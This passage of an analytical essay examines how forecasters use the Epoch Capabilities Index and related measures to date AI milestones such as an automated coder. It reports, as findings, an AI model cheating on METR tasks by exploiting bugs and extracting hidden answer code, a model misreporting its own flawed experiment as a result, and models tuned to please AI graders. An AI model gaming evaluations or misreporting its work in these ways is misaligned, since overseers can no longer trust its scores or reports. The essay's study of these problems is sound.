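An index gives some protection against this. When a developer trains for one benchmark, the model's score on it is higher than its other results predict, so it raises the index less than it would raise a simple average. This doesn't work if the developer trains for most of the benchmarks, because all the scores then rise together, as they would if the model had become more capable in general. A one-dimensional equation could fit these inflated scores very well, leaving no unusual errors to reveal the training. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*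 describes what ECI measures as a propensity to get high scores across benchmarks, which overlaps with capability but isn't the same thing.

Such training also inflates estimates of the efficiency gain, by an amount that depends on b, the number of points per OOM. If it gives a new model x index points that don't reflect any useful ability, then

measured efficiency gain = useful efficiency gain × 10^(x/b)

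With b at 8.8, a model that scores 8.8 points higher than an older one trained with the same compute appears to show a tenfold efficiency gain. If three of those points came from training for the tests, the useful gain was only 4.6-fold. If training for the tests added three points every year, the estimated cumulative gain would be about ten times too high after three years.

The error arises only if training for the tests has increased. If such training had also added three points to the older model's score, the difference between the two scores would be correct. An increase is plausible, because developers now buy large amounts of specialised training material, including simulated workplaces for reinforcement learning. But some of this material resembles work that customers will pay for, and learning from it makes a model more useful as well as better at tests. Nobody has measured how many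 index points reflect greater usefulness and how many reflect only better test performance.

A forecaster can't detect the problem by comparing the index with effective compute, because both rely on the same scores and will agree even while overstating useful progress. For instance, if three of the 15 points a year are of no practical use, a milestone 30 useful points away will take two and a half years to reach instead of two. She would need evidence from outside the benchmarks to notice the delay.

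Users' experience is one source of such evidence, though an unsystematic one. GPT-6.2 Astra shares the top spot on ECI with Claude Fable 5.2, but thezvi, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, reports that most of the feedback on Astra was negative. He writes that it solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted, and that it is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly. Such complaints can reflect a model's manner as well as its ability, so grading models on real work is more informative.

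### Giving AI models a research institute's work

Hong and colleagues did this with tasks from their own workplace, Epoch AI. Their colleague Anson Ho had earlier tried to get AI to do his job, but it failed every task he set. For the larger test, published in October 2026, they gave six models 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and the design of research projects. According to Epoch AI, each model received its own workspace, a Google account, and about as much background as a new employee would get. It had one attempt at each task, without human help.

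The graders checked the work on each task against a list of requirements that a human employee's work would also have to meet. If an AI met all of them, Epoch AI could hand the task over to AI. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, meeting 65% of the requirements on average, but all of their work would have been rejected or sent back for revision if a person had submitted it.

The models did better at well-defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at work that called for judgement. Fable 5.1 had plenty of examples to follow when it had to design a graphic in Epoch AI's style, but it still included too much information. In a pilot experiment, Astra limited the models it was studying to so few tokens that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities.

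In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, published on 17 November, Hong (2026) tested six newer models, including the two that lead ECI, on real Epoch AI tasks. None met the institute's standard for employees, so the highest benchmark scores didn't yet mean a model could do this work unsupervised.

These results are consistent with ECI ranking models well. In October, the best performers were among the highest-scoring models on the index, and models with openly available parameters, which tend to score lower, struggled even with well-defined tasks. But the index did not show how far the leading models were from an acceptable standard.

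Hong and colleagues point out that an AI that meets 65% of a job's requirements isn't necessarily 65% of the way to doing the job, because the remaining requirements may be the hardest. Suppose a task has ten requirements and a model has the same, independent chance of meeting each. If that chance is 65%, the model completes the whole task about 1% of the time. If it is 95%, the model completes it about 60% of the time. Steady improvement on individual requirements can therefore produce almost no acceptable work for a long time and then a great deal of it quickly.

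The Remote Labor Index may show the start of such a rise. It measures how often human evaluators judge an AI agent's work on a freelance project to be at least as good as a paid professional's. The best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects when the benchmark came out. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* later reported 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, which newer models have since replaced. Part of the increase came from better software around the models rather than from the models themselves.

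Epoch AI's test is a limited guide to other jobs. The October version had only 11 tasks, all from one small research institute that also set the standard, and a single attempt is weak evidence of how reliably a model can do something. Epoch AI had also removed a basic task, making charts, because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably on the first try. The institute now partly automates that step. If researchers drop tasks once AI can do them, the finding that no model meets the standard on the rest is less surprising, and average scores from different editions may understate progress.

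The pattern of failures still matters for the AI Futures Model, which treats coding and research taste (the skill of choosing and interpreting experiments) as separate abilities but makes both rise with effective compute. If its users calibrate both against ECI, they assume that a given score always corresponds to the same level of each. Astra's failed pilot experiment is slight evidence that research taste may lag behind programming. If it does, a forecast based on a single score could be about right for when coding is automated but too early for when research is.

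## From index points to dated milestones

If the best ECI score keeps rising by 15 points a year from its August 2026 level of 161, it will reach 191 in August 2028. We can't tell from that score whether a model could replace a company's software engineers. Converting it into effective compute doesn't help, because the practical meaning of a FLOP figure is no more obvious. The forecaster needs a second function that links the scale to a quantity whose value at the milestone she can defend. The AI Futures Project uses three such quantities: time horizon, revenue and coding uplift.

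In their simplest form, the three links work in the same way. The quantity grows exponentially with the index, doubling every d points. If it is y₀ today and y* at the milestone, and the index rises v points a year, then

years to the milestone = d × log₂(y* / y₀) / v

Forecasters estimate v from past scores and d by comparing those scores with the quantity. They usually set the threshold y* by judgement, because no company has reached the milestone yet.

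### Time horizon

Ho and colleagues estimated the link to time horizon by fitting a straight line to about 60% of the models that METR had measured, and testing it on the rest. They related each model's capability score, C, to the logarithm of its 50% time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time. The result was

horizon in minutes = exp(3.69 × C − 4.58)

with an R² of 0.85, which means that the line explained 85% of the variation. Most single benchmarks did worse. GPQA Diamond explained 75%, and the median for the 18 benchmarks with enough data was 62%. FrontierMath explained 97%, but only about ten models had both results, and a high correlation is easy to get with so few.

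The formula gives 3.8 minutes for GPT-4, 46 minutes for o1 and 3.0 hours for GPT-5. METR's estimates, which Lee (2026) lists in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, are 4 minutes, 40 minutes and 3 hours. The fitted slope is about 4.5 ECI points per doubling. Epoch AI gave a figure of about 5 points when it launched the index, and it warns that a linear index doesn't make other quantities linear in it.

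Ho and colleagues extended their capability trend to October 2028, when it reaches about 4.4, or 192 on the ECI scale. They put the corresponding time horizon at 17 weeks, with a 95% interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks. The formula gives minutes, and its result matches 17 weeks only if a week has 168 hours and C is about 4.5 rather than 4.4. METR measures working time, so the forecast is equivalent to about 71 weeks of 40 hours, or 1.4 years of full-time work.

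The first results after the forecast were somewhat above the trend. GPT-5 had a time horizon of 3 hours in August 2025, and the fitted growth rate of 7.6-fold a year would raise that to about 8 hours by February 2026. METR estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which was released that month. In December 2025, Epoch AI had also used ECI to predict the horizons of individual models. According to Aigazine, it predicted 3.5 hours for GPT-5.2, and METR later estimated about 6. Part of the difference may come from METR's revised task suite, which gave a steeper trend than the old one.

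These results are a weak test, because METR's interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. With a doubling every four months, that range covers 15 months of progress. Opus 4.6 had solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, so METR had little evidence of the longest tasks the model could complete. Lee reports that METR's David Rein called the measurement "extremely noisy".

Forecasters began to use index scores in place of measured horizons for stronger models. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*, a post on the blog abstatisticalconsulting, fitted horizons to Anthropic's version of the index with an R² above 0.99. It predicted 50% horizons of 18.8 hours for Claude Opus 4.7 and 40.3 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. The longest task in METR's suite at the time took 30 hours and very few took more than 16, so METR couldn't have confirmed the second figure. The predicted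 80% horizons, 2.6 and 5.5 hours, were within the measurable range.

A fit this close is weak evidence that the line will hold beyond the data, and the scores can also change. With Opus 4.8, Anthropic calculated its index from 11 evaluations instead of 25. All the values moved slightly, so abstatisticalconsulting had to estimate the relationship again in *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI*.

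The straight line may also be the wrong shape. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of human working time. Difficulty was nearly flat for tasks of 2 to 30 minutes and rose steadily outside that range. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for an AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. By Ho and colleagues' formula, the flat range corresponds to ECI scores from about 121 to 138, roughly from Claude 2 to o1-mini. A line fitted partly to those models may make later doublings look easier than they are.

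METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated, by exploiting bugs or using forbidden methods, more often than any public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The measured horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and treated cheating, so two researchers with the same index score and test runs could get different values of d.

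METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), appeared on 20 November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added much longer and more open-ended tasks and found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially. Models did worse at tasks that required judgement. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of them useful. A time horizon estimated from tasks with checkable answers could therefore reach the forecaster's threshold while a model still lacked judgement that the milestone requires.

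Naam makes a broader version of this objection in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He compares horizons extrapolated from ECI with data from OpenAI and Google on how their staff use AI, and finds that the extrapolations greatly overstate the length of real research tasks AI can complete. OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success also grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the extrapolations predicted. The comparison is inexact because staff may give AI harder or vaguer tasks as it improves, and Naam uses little data from Anthropic. But if the horizon grows more slowly on real tasks than on test tasks, the forecaster needs a larger d as well as a higher threshold.

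### Choosing a horizon for the automated coder

Even a perfect link would not settle what time horizon an automated coder needs. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo lowered his median estimate of the required 80% time horizon from three years to one year because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. He also lowered his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and his median date for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

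Most of that change comes from the shorter doubling time, which applies to every remaining doubling. Lowering the threshold by a factor of three removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months at the new rate.

Suppose we start from the 5.5 hours predicted for Mythos Preview in April 2026 and count a year as 2,000 working hours. To reach one year, the horizon has to grow about 360-fold, which is 8.5 doublings. If each doubling takes four months, this takes 34 months and the automated coder arrives in February 2029. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, it takes 24 months and the automated coder arrives in April 2028.

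The second assumption is plausible because a model that can recover from its mistakes may be able to work on longer and longer tasks. But the AI Futures Project says that people disagree strongly about how much the trend should bend, which can lead to vastly different predictions. It also doubts that any finite horizon corresponds to the automated coder. These are the main reasons it looked for other links.

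### Revenue

Customers pay for work that benchmarks may miss, so revenue is a useful check on whether higher scores bring more practical value. The group estimates that the leading developer's revenue grows tenfold for every 15 ECI points, or doubles every 4.5 points.

Capability isn't the only cause of this growth. A company can also earn more by using a larger share of its chips to serve customers, or by charging more relative to the cost of running its models. Suppose revenue grew tenfold while the index rose 15 points, but a factor of two came from doubling the share of chips that serve customers. Better models then account for only a fivefold rise, and at that rate a tenfold rise from capability alone would take 21 points. The company can't keep doubling that share.

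New products can also make revenue rise faster than capability. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, reached annualised revenue of over $2.5 billion nine months after its release, according to the AI Futures Project. Better models helped, but so did having a convenient product for an existing demand. Anthropic's revenue had grown tenfold annually for several years, but the group expects revenue growth to slow soon and uses a median of fivefold to sevenfold a year.

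A company's revenue when it first builds an automated coder is hard to predict. Thezvi's *AI #190* gives Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 as $16.8 billion, or about $67 billion a year. For the automated coder to arrive in May 2028, 21 months after the middle of that quarter, the revenue threshold would have to be about $1.1 trillion a year if revenue grew fivefold annually, or $2.0 trillion if it grew sevenfold. A company might automate its own programming well before it earned that much, especially if it kept its best models for internal use. It might also earn more than that while still relying on human programmers.

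### Coding uplift

The AI Futures Project gives most weight to coding uplift, partly because the value required for an automated coder is less uncertain. Kokotajlo's median guesses, including a required uplift of 20, originally gave a date of May 2028 for an automated coder.

The index affects this date through the doubling time. Anthropic's staff surveys imply that uplift minus one doubled about every two months. The group lengthened this to 3.5 months because Mythos Preview scored above the trend on Anthropic's index. This correction implies that an on-trend model would have reached Mythos Preview's score in October 2026, about 12.5 months after Claude Sonnet 4.5 (the earlier model in the comparison), instead of in April.

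| Doubling time of uplift minus one | Basis | Date of 20-fold uplift |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | Surveys, actual dates | Spring 2027 |
| 3.5 months | Surveys, corrected with the index | November 2027 |
| 5 months | Kokotajlo's median | May 2028 |

The correction alone delays the date by about six months. The correction is right if Mythos Preview was a one-off jump, but if it was part of a lasting acceleration, the correction removes growth that the forecaster should have kept. There is some reason to suspect a lasting acceleration, since METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed by October 2026 (with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, as reported in Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*).

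Staff may overestimate how much AI helps them. The AI Futures Project argues that this wouldn't change the doubling time much unless the bias had grown. That is true if staff always overstate uplift minus one by the same factor, but the small starting value makes the result sensitive to other errors. The corrected doubling time would be 2.9 months if the true uplift with Sonnet 4.5 was 1.15 instead of 1.25, and 4.3 months if it was 1.4.

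Later surveys gave much higher figures. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that employees answering informal polls in October put the speed-up from the latest model as high as 12-fold. If accurate, a 12-fold speed-up would be less than one doubling short of the threshold of 20. METR considered the polls very weak evidence, because staff had put little effort into their answers and because faster work by individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

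A reader of the August update raised a more basic objection, that uplift measures how fast people work with AI, while the automated coder is defined by what happens without them. Suppose AI does 95% of a company's programming instantly and people do the other 5% at their old speed. The company works 20 times as fast, but it can't dismiss its programmers, because the remaining work would stop. Uplift could therefore reach 20-fold while the automated coder is still some way off.

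The full AI Futures Model deals with this by representing programming as a range of tasks of different difficulty, all of which AI can eventually do. How automation proceeds depends on today's uplift, how widely the tasks vary in difficulty, and the capability at which AI can do all of them. The group sets that last capability directly when it uses time horizon or revenue. When it uses uplift, it calculates the capability from a chosen value for today's rate of uplift growth. The model then gives a median uplift of 32 when the automated coder arrives. This answers the reader's objection only if the assumed range of tasks is realistic, since today's growth rate is weak evidence about the hardest tasks.

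### What agreement between the methods is worth

Kokotajlo wrote that all three methods had independently given him basically the same date for the automated coder, which struck him. He said he hadn't worked out the dates in his head while choosing the parameters, and that the agreement made him slightly more confident in the forecast.

The methods use different evidence, namely METR's task results, company accounts and staff surveys. They could easily have implied dates ten years apart, so it is informative that they didn't. If the revenue link had given 2040, Kokotajlo would have had good reason to doubt either that link or the others.

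But all three methods use the same simulated growth in capability. The uplift calculation implies that the automated coder arrives when the ECI reaches about 187.5, which is 26.5 points above the August level. If the other two methods imply the same score, and the index rises by 10 points a year instead of 15, all three will agree on a date that is almost 11 months too early.

A simple calculation shows how much shared errors matter. If three forecasts have equally large errors, and the correlation between each pair is ρ, averaging them reduces uncertainty as much as averaging

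3 / (1 + 2ρ)

independent forecasts would. With no correlation, this is 3. With a correlation of 0.5 it is 1.5, and with 0.8 it is about 1.2. Nobody has measured the correlation here, but the common growth path makes a high value likely.

All three methods also depend on Kokotajlo's judgement. He chose their thresholds and growth rates after publishing forecasts of his own, and several of these values could have been quite different. With a constant four-month doubling time, the horizon calculation above gave February 2029, nine months later than the uplift calculation. Making each doubling 10% shorter brought the two within a month of each other. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that its forecasters may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views, though they tried not to look at the results while choosing parameters. Lifland did look at the simple uplift model's results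 before setting his uplift parameters.

In the spring, when the group's model relied on time horizon, Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder was mid-2028 and Lifland's was mid-2030. Their medians were two years apart with the same model, so close agreement between three methods with one person's parameters is weak evidence of how large the total uncertainty is.

Kokotajlo mentions a fourth source of evidence, which is how fast the real world is moving compared with the *AI 2027* scenario. At 75% of the scenario's speed, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60% in early 2028. This comparison doesn't rely on the simulation, but it isn't a separate source of data, because the group estimates the speed partly from coding uplift.

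The agreement makes it less likely that one of the thresholds is absurd or that one of the data series is badly misleading, but it provides almost no evidence about whether capability will keep growing at the assumed rate.

### How errors in points become errors in months

At 15 points a year, each point corresponds to 0.8 months. If the milestone is a fixed score of 187.5, overestimating today's best score by three points makes the forecast about 2.4 months too early. If the forecaster instead defines the milestone as 26.5 points above today's score, as the simple uplift calculation in effect does, the same mistake doesn't change the forecast date, because the milestone moves up by the same three points.

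Errors in the threshold usually matter more. The table converts some of the disagreements above into points and months. It uses 4.5 points per doubling for time horizon and revenue, and 6.25 for uplift, which corresponds to Kokotajlo's five months.

| Change in the threshold | Index points | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| 80% time horizon of three years instead of one | 7 | 6 months |
| Revenue three times as high | 7 | 6 months |
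| Coding uplift of 32 instead of 20 | 4 | 3.5 months |

The delays are short because exponential growth covers a factor of three quickly. This helps a forecaster who is unsure of the threshold, but only if the growth continues. If the index rose by only 5 points a year, the same disagreement about time horizon would move the date by 17 months.

Independent errors can be combined by taking the square root of the sum of their squares. Suppose the standard errors are 2 points for today's score, 8 points for the threshold and 2 points a year for the growth rate. With 26.5 points to go, they contribute 1.6, 6.4 and 2.8 months of uncertainty respectively, for a combined standard error of 7.2 months. A 90% interval around May 2028 would run from about May 2027 to May 2029. Halving the error in today's score would shorten the interval by less than a month, while halving the error in the threshold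 would shorten it by almost nine months.

This interval is still too narrow, because it assumes that the links have the right shape and that the model leaves out nothing important. Brendan Halstead, who co-wrote the August update, thought the model's results looked too confident for this reason, so he lowered its probability of an automated coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%, and by January 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%. Lifland also pushed his forecast later to allow for unknown mistakes. He had done the same with the group's previous model, which predicted a similar milestone for December 2028, and he now thinks his own median of 2030 looks closer to the truth.

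## Forecasting when compute slows, run-time spending grows or AI speeds up research

The uncertainty estimate for May 2028 assumed that the forecast growth rate of the ECI could be off by a couple of points a year. The error could be much larger, because the growth has several causes. Scores rise when developers use more training compute, improve their software, or let models compute for longer on each answer. A forecaster can safely extrapolate the trend only while these causes keep contributing in the same proportions.

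### Freezing training compute

Suppose developers had stopped increasing training compute in August 2026, while software kept improving at the same rate. The index would rise only by software's share of the 15 points a year. If training compute had been growing fivefold a year, that share would be 8.8 points if software efficiency grew tenfold a year and 6.1 if it grew threefold. The table shows when the index would reach 187.5, the score that Kokotajlo's uplift calculation implies for the automated coder.

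| Scenario | Growth of the index (points a year) | Date of 187.5 |
|---|---|---|
| No freeze | 15 | May 2028 |
| Freeze, efficiency rising 10x a year | 8.8 | August 2029 |
| Freeze, efficiency rising 3x a year | 6.1 | December 2030 |

Both assumptions predict 15 points a year until the freeze, so they fit the index history equally well. Even perfectly accurate scores from that period couldn't show which is right.

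Instead of the efficiency gain, a forecaster can use Ho and colleagues' direct estimate of what software adds at fixed compute, which converts to about 7 ECI points a year, with a range of 2 to 12. The remaining 26.5 points would take just over two years at the top of that range and about eleven years at the bottom.

Epoch AI observed that models had recently improved without much growth in training compute. This suggests that compute contributed less to the rise in capability than assumed in either calculation, so a freeze in training compute would slow progress less. But some of the improvement could have come from longer run-time reasoning, which may not keep growing.

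### When slower compute growth also slows software

The freeze example assumes that software progress doesn't depend on chips. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, by Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker, makes the opposite assumption, that researchers can improve software only as fast as they can run experiments. It has two equations. In the notation used so far, with H for time horizon and X for the compute spent on experiments, they are

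H = F(g × C)

growth rate of g = k × X^λ / g^β

In the first equation, time horizon is some function F of effective compute. In the second, k is a constant, λ measures how much extra experiments speed up research, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, as in the AI Futures Model.

If F is smooth, the first equation implies that

growth rate of H = γ × (growth rate of C + growth rate of g)

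where γ is the percentage by which the horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1%. The second equation determines how fast g grows in the long run. If g^β rises faster than X^λ, software progress slows down, and if it rises more slowly, progress speeds up. The two therefore end up growing at the same rate, which makes the growth rate of g equal to λ/β times the growth rate of X. If a company also keeps dividing its research compute between training and experiments in the same proportions, C and X both grow as fast as the total, and

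growth rate of H = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth rate of research compute

From 2019 to 2025, time horizon and compute each grew at a roughly constant rate. The researchers conclude that γ was constant too. If γ stays constant, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of time horizon.

The same reasoning applies to ECI if the index rises linearly with the logarithm of effective compute. Suppose the growth of compute halves, from 0.70 to 0.35 OOMs a year. If software progress is unaffected, the index rises by 11.9 points a year when software efficiency grows tenfold a year, or 10.5 when it grows threefold. If software progress depends on compute and slows in proportion, the index rises by 7.5 points a year in both cases, so the forecaster doesn't need to know how much software contributed.

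After a complete freeze on research compute, software progress in this model fades at a speed that depends on β. Whitfill and his co-authors estimate that efficiency was rising about 3.5-fold a year, with a 95% interval of 1.9 to 37. If progress starts at the 3.5-fold rate and β is 1, it would slow to half its original rate in about ten months.

The researchers tested whether γ is constant by comparing models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 families. They estimated most of the horizons from benchmark scores. A single slope explained 91% of the variation that remained after they allowed for differences between families and benchmarks. The line flattened for the largest models, perhaps because those models had too little training text for their size. Correcting for this raised the share explained to 95%. The researchers call the evidence consistent with their theory but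 not decisive, since it comes from only two families.

The forecast uses OpenAI's compute spending since 2018 and the company's own projections to 2030, as reported in the press. In these projections, growth slows from about 2028. A one-month time horizon at 50% success then arrives in 2033 instead of 2029, and at 80% success it arrives seven years later than the trend suggests. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the growth they require comes after the slowdown begins.

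When the researchers assumed that software progress depends on staff as well as compute, halving compute growth reduced time-horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. Letting γ fall as compute increased, as the flattening line suggests it might, had a larger effect, lengthening the delay in reaching a one-week horizon from two years to seven.

The dates are already outdated because they assume that time horizon doubles every seven months, while recent estimates are closer to four. GPT-5 had a time horizon of 3 hours in August 2025, and reaching one month of work, about 167 hours, takes another 5.8 doublings. AI would get there in early 2029 at seven months per doubling, but in mid-2027 at four months, before OpenAI's projected slowdown begins. The faster growth also weakens the argument, which requires both time horizon and compute to have grown steadily. If time horizon growth sped up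 while compute growth didn't, something other than compute was contributing.

One possible contributor is AI that does research. In the model, compute is the only limit, so extra researchers, human or AI, make no difference. This rules out a software-only takeoff, in which AI systems improve their own software faster and faster on existing chips. The forecasts are meant to apply only until such a takeoff begins.

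### Spending more computation on each answer

With the same training compute, a model can often score higher by writing out more intermediate steps or by trying several solutions and checking them.

When a model had results from several test settings, Ho and colleagues used the best result. An index built this way measures what a model can do at the most favorable setting tested. This helps forecast when a capability will first appear. It is less useful for predicting when AI will replace employees, because a model that needs ten times as much computation per answer can do only a tenth as much work on the same chips.

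Using the best result also biases scores upward. Suppose a model performs equally well at four settings, and each score has an independent random error with a standard deviation of two percentage points. The best of the four scores will on average be about two points above the model's true score. If testers try more settings each year, part of the rise in scores will come from taking the best of a larger number of noisy results.

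In 2025 scores, extended reasoning added 4.4 points to Claude Sonnet 4.5's ECI. That equals three and a half months of progress at 15 points a year, or 3.2 times as much effective compute at 8.8 points per OOM. Increasing reasoning effort in models that already reasoned made hardly any difference. OpenAI's o3 had scores within 0.2 points of each other at two settings, and GPT-5 scored 0.4 points lower at its high setting than at its medium one. Most of the gain may therefore come from introducing reasoning, which a developer can do only once.

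The 2026 evidence comes from individual tests and is mixed. Anthropic measured how much its models could speed up the training of a small language model. Claude Opus 4.7 averaged a 51-fold speed-up, while its successor, Opus 4.8, averaged only 33-fold. Opus 4.8's best attempts came close to those of Opus 4.7, but it usually stopped after one further round of improvements, so the difference seems to reflect how long the model kept working more than its ability.

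In a biology test, Anthropic gave models 24 hours instead of two, twice as many tokens, and reports from eight earlier attempts. Claude Mythos 5.1 improved on every measure, but the reports may have helped more than the extra time. Extra effort doesn't always help. When Anthropic asked models to design 30 proteins in 24 hours, Mythos 5 produced all 30. Claude Opus 5 fell short in both of its runs, one at high effort and one at maximum, because it kept getting stuck checking its own work.

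These tests don't measure how many index points a year come from longer reasoning, but suppose each tenfold increase in run-time computation adds 4 points and testers allow three times as much each year. Longer reasoning would then contribute 1.9 of the 15 points gained each year. If the allowance stopped growing because of cost, the index would rise by 13.1 points a year and reach 187.5 about three months later than it otherwise would. Conversely, during a freeze on training compute, developers could use spare chips to let their models reason for longer, which would keep scores rising for a while and hide part of the slowdown.

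### When AI speeds up the research

Automated research could change the trend by far more than this. If more capable models speed up the research that improves them, the index will rise faster, but it will accelerate less than software progress does, because training compute will still contribute the same amount. If AI doubled the speed of software progress, the index would rise by 24 points a year, assuming software efficiency now improves tenfold a year, or by 21 points if it improves threefold. To double the index's growth, software progress would have to become 2.7 times as fast in the tenfold case and 3.5 times as fast in the threefold case.

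Published estimates disagree about how much AI assistance this would take. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold uplift from Claude Mythos Preview, but Anthropic estimated that this made its overall progress less than twice as fast, because promising ideas still need compute for testing. It estimated that doubling the pace would take roughly ten times that uplift. If the pace of progress rises as a power of uplift, a fourfold uplift speeds it up by a factor of about 1.3.

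The variant of the *Compute Slowdowns* model that includes staff uses an estimate for OpenAI in which research effort depends on labour to the power 0.67 and compute to the power 0.33. If the pace of software progress is proportional to research effort, a fourfold rise in labour makes progress 2.5 times as fast. Doubling the growth of the index would then take an uplift of only about 4.4 to 6.4, compared with Anthropic's figure of around 40. The comparison is rough, since staff who finish their tasks four times as fast don't necessarily do four times as much useful research. Most of the disagreement is over how tightly a shortage of chips limits what extra researchers can achieve, which can't be determined from the index in advance.

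The feedback might also die out. Economists describe it with a number, r, where doubling all the research done so far multiplies software efficiency by 2^r. If r is above 1, progress can keep accelerating without more chips. In a review for Epoch AI, Ho reports that published estimates of r fall on both sides of 1, but they are based on efficiency rising threefold a year. Using tenfold instead would roughly double them. However, they are too high because they leave out gains that appear only as training compute grows. Ho thinks the bottlenecks are probably strong and puts the chance of five OOMs of software progress in a year at something like 15%. Five OOMs would add 44 points to the index, at 8.8 points per OOM.

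### How soon the index would reveal an acceleration

Ho and colleagues tested this with simulated data. They created models whose capabilities rose steadily and then suddenly rose twice as fast, along with benchmarks that got harder at a constant rate. They calculated an index from the simulated scores and fitted two connected straight lines to the best models, with the point where the lines met also fitted to the data. They counted the acceleration as detected if the second line was steep enough relative to the first.

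With moderate noise in the scores, detecting the acceleration took two to three months. Increasing the noise eightfold made detection take about four times as long. A fourfold or eightfold acceleration was only slightly quicker to detect than a twofold one. Detection was 27% faster when every model accelerated than when only a quarter did, which matters if one company automates its research before the others.

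The method's drawback is its high rate of false alarms, which averaged 38% and ranged from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the period covered. If there is a one-in-five chance that an acceleration has begun, and the method always detects a real one, an alarm would be right only about 40% of the time. The researchers recommend using the method to decide when to look for other evidence.

The two or three months also begin when capabilities start to rise faster, which happens some time after AI starts to help with research. A developer has to train a model with the improved methods before its scores can benefit.

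Once AI is helping with research, a forecaster can easily count that help twice. The AI Futures Project did so until August by treating today's progress as unaided. Someone who extends an index trend can make a similar mistake. Suppose AI already makes software progress 1.3 times as fast, and she expects this factor to reach 2. The observed 15 points a year already include the present help, so software progress should speed up by a factor of 2/1.3, or 1.54. Assuming a tenfold efficiency gain, the index would then grow by about 20 points a year. If she doubled the software contribution instead, she would get 24, which is too high.

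### Anthropic's own index

Since April 2026, Anthropic has used its version of ECI to look for this kind of acceleration in its own models, reporting the results in system cards, the documents that describe how it tested each new model. According to the card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic treats each level of reasoning effort as a separate model when calculating the index. For the trend, it uses only the highest-scoring setting of each Claude model, and only models that set a new company record. It then fits two straight lines and divides the later slope by the earlier one.

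The company tried three breakpoints, the points where the lines met, and found ratios between 1.86 and 4.3 depending on which it used. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a summary of the method, gives the slopes.

| Breakpoint | Earlier slope (points a year) | Later slope (points a year) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.8 | 29.6 | 2.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
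| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 |

The highest ratio deserves little weight. Mythos Preview was the only record-setting model after Opus 4.6, and it appeared about two months later. Few benchmarks were hard enough to measure Mythos Preview precisely, and Anthropic considered the choice of benchmarks the greatest source of uncertainty. The ratio did stay fairly stable when Anthropic left out groups of benchmarks or models.

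A bend caused by one model could be the start of a faster trend or a single jump. A reader commenting on *Over eight months of progress in two*, an analysis of Mythos Preview, quoted Anthropic's estimate that the model was about 5.8 points above the old trend line. That is four or five months of progress at the earlier rate. Later system cards added the following scores. The first row is Anthropic's recalculated figure from June.

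| Model | System card | Score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 158.9 | 156.2–162.8 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | June 2026 | 161.3 | 157.3–165.4 |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 162.1 | 158.0–167.3 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | 162.0 | 158.2–169.0 |

Mythos 5 was about as far above the old line as Mythos Preview had been. Anthropic argued that self-reinforcing acceleration would have put Mythos 5 further above it, and concluded that the line had shifted upwards once and kept its old slope. The scores support this only weakly. Over two months, the old slope predicts a rise of 2.6 points and the steeper slope about 4.8. The measured rise was 2.4 points, but the interval for Mythos 5 is eight points wide.

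Anthropic found no further acceleration in the index with Opus 5, though it called the picture "not conclusive" because earlier Opus models had followed the old trend. It again found none after Mythos 5.1. In August, however, it had reported that it was less confident than before that the risk from automated research was low, partly because of "early signs of potential acceleration".

Released models may not show how fast a company is advancing. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) discusses a model that Anthropic kept for internal use. It was only 1.5 points ahead on the index, or about a month of progress, but did much better than Mythos Preview on a test of how well it could stand in for the company's researchers. Thezvi guesses that Anthropic deliberately left out many general skills. If so, a company that trained its models mainly for research could speed up its own work long before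 a general index showed it.

METR estimated in November that scores on Anthropic's index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The April fit that used Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, as a breakpoint had already given a ratio of 2.0. A lasting acceleration fits METR's estimate better than the single jump described in June, but the slope alone doesn't exclude a jump. A single jump of 5.8 points halfway through a year of otherwise steady growth would make a straight line fitted to that year about 1.6 times as steep as before, which is near the bottom of METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

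### Why a steeper slope doesn't identify its cause

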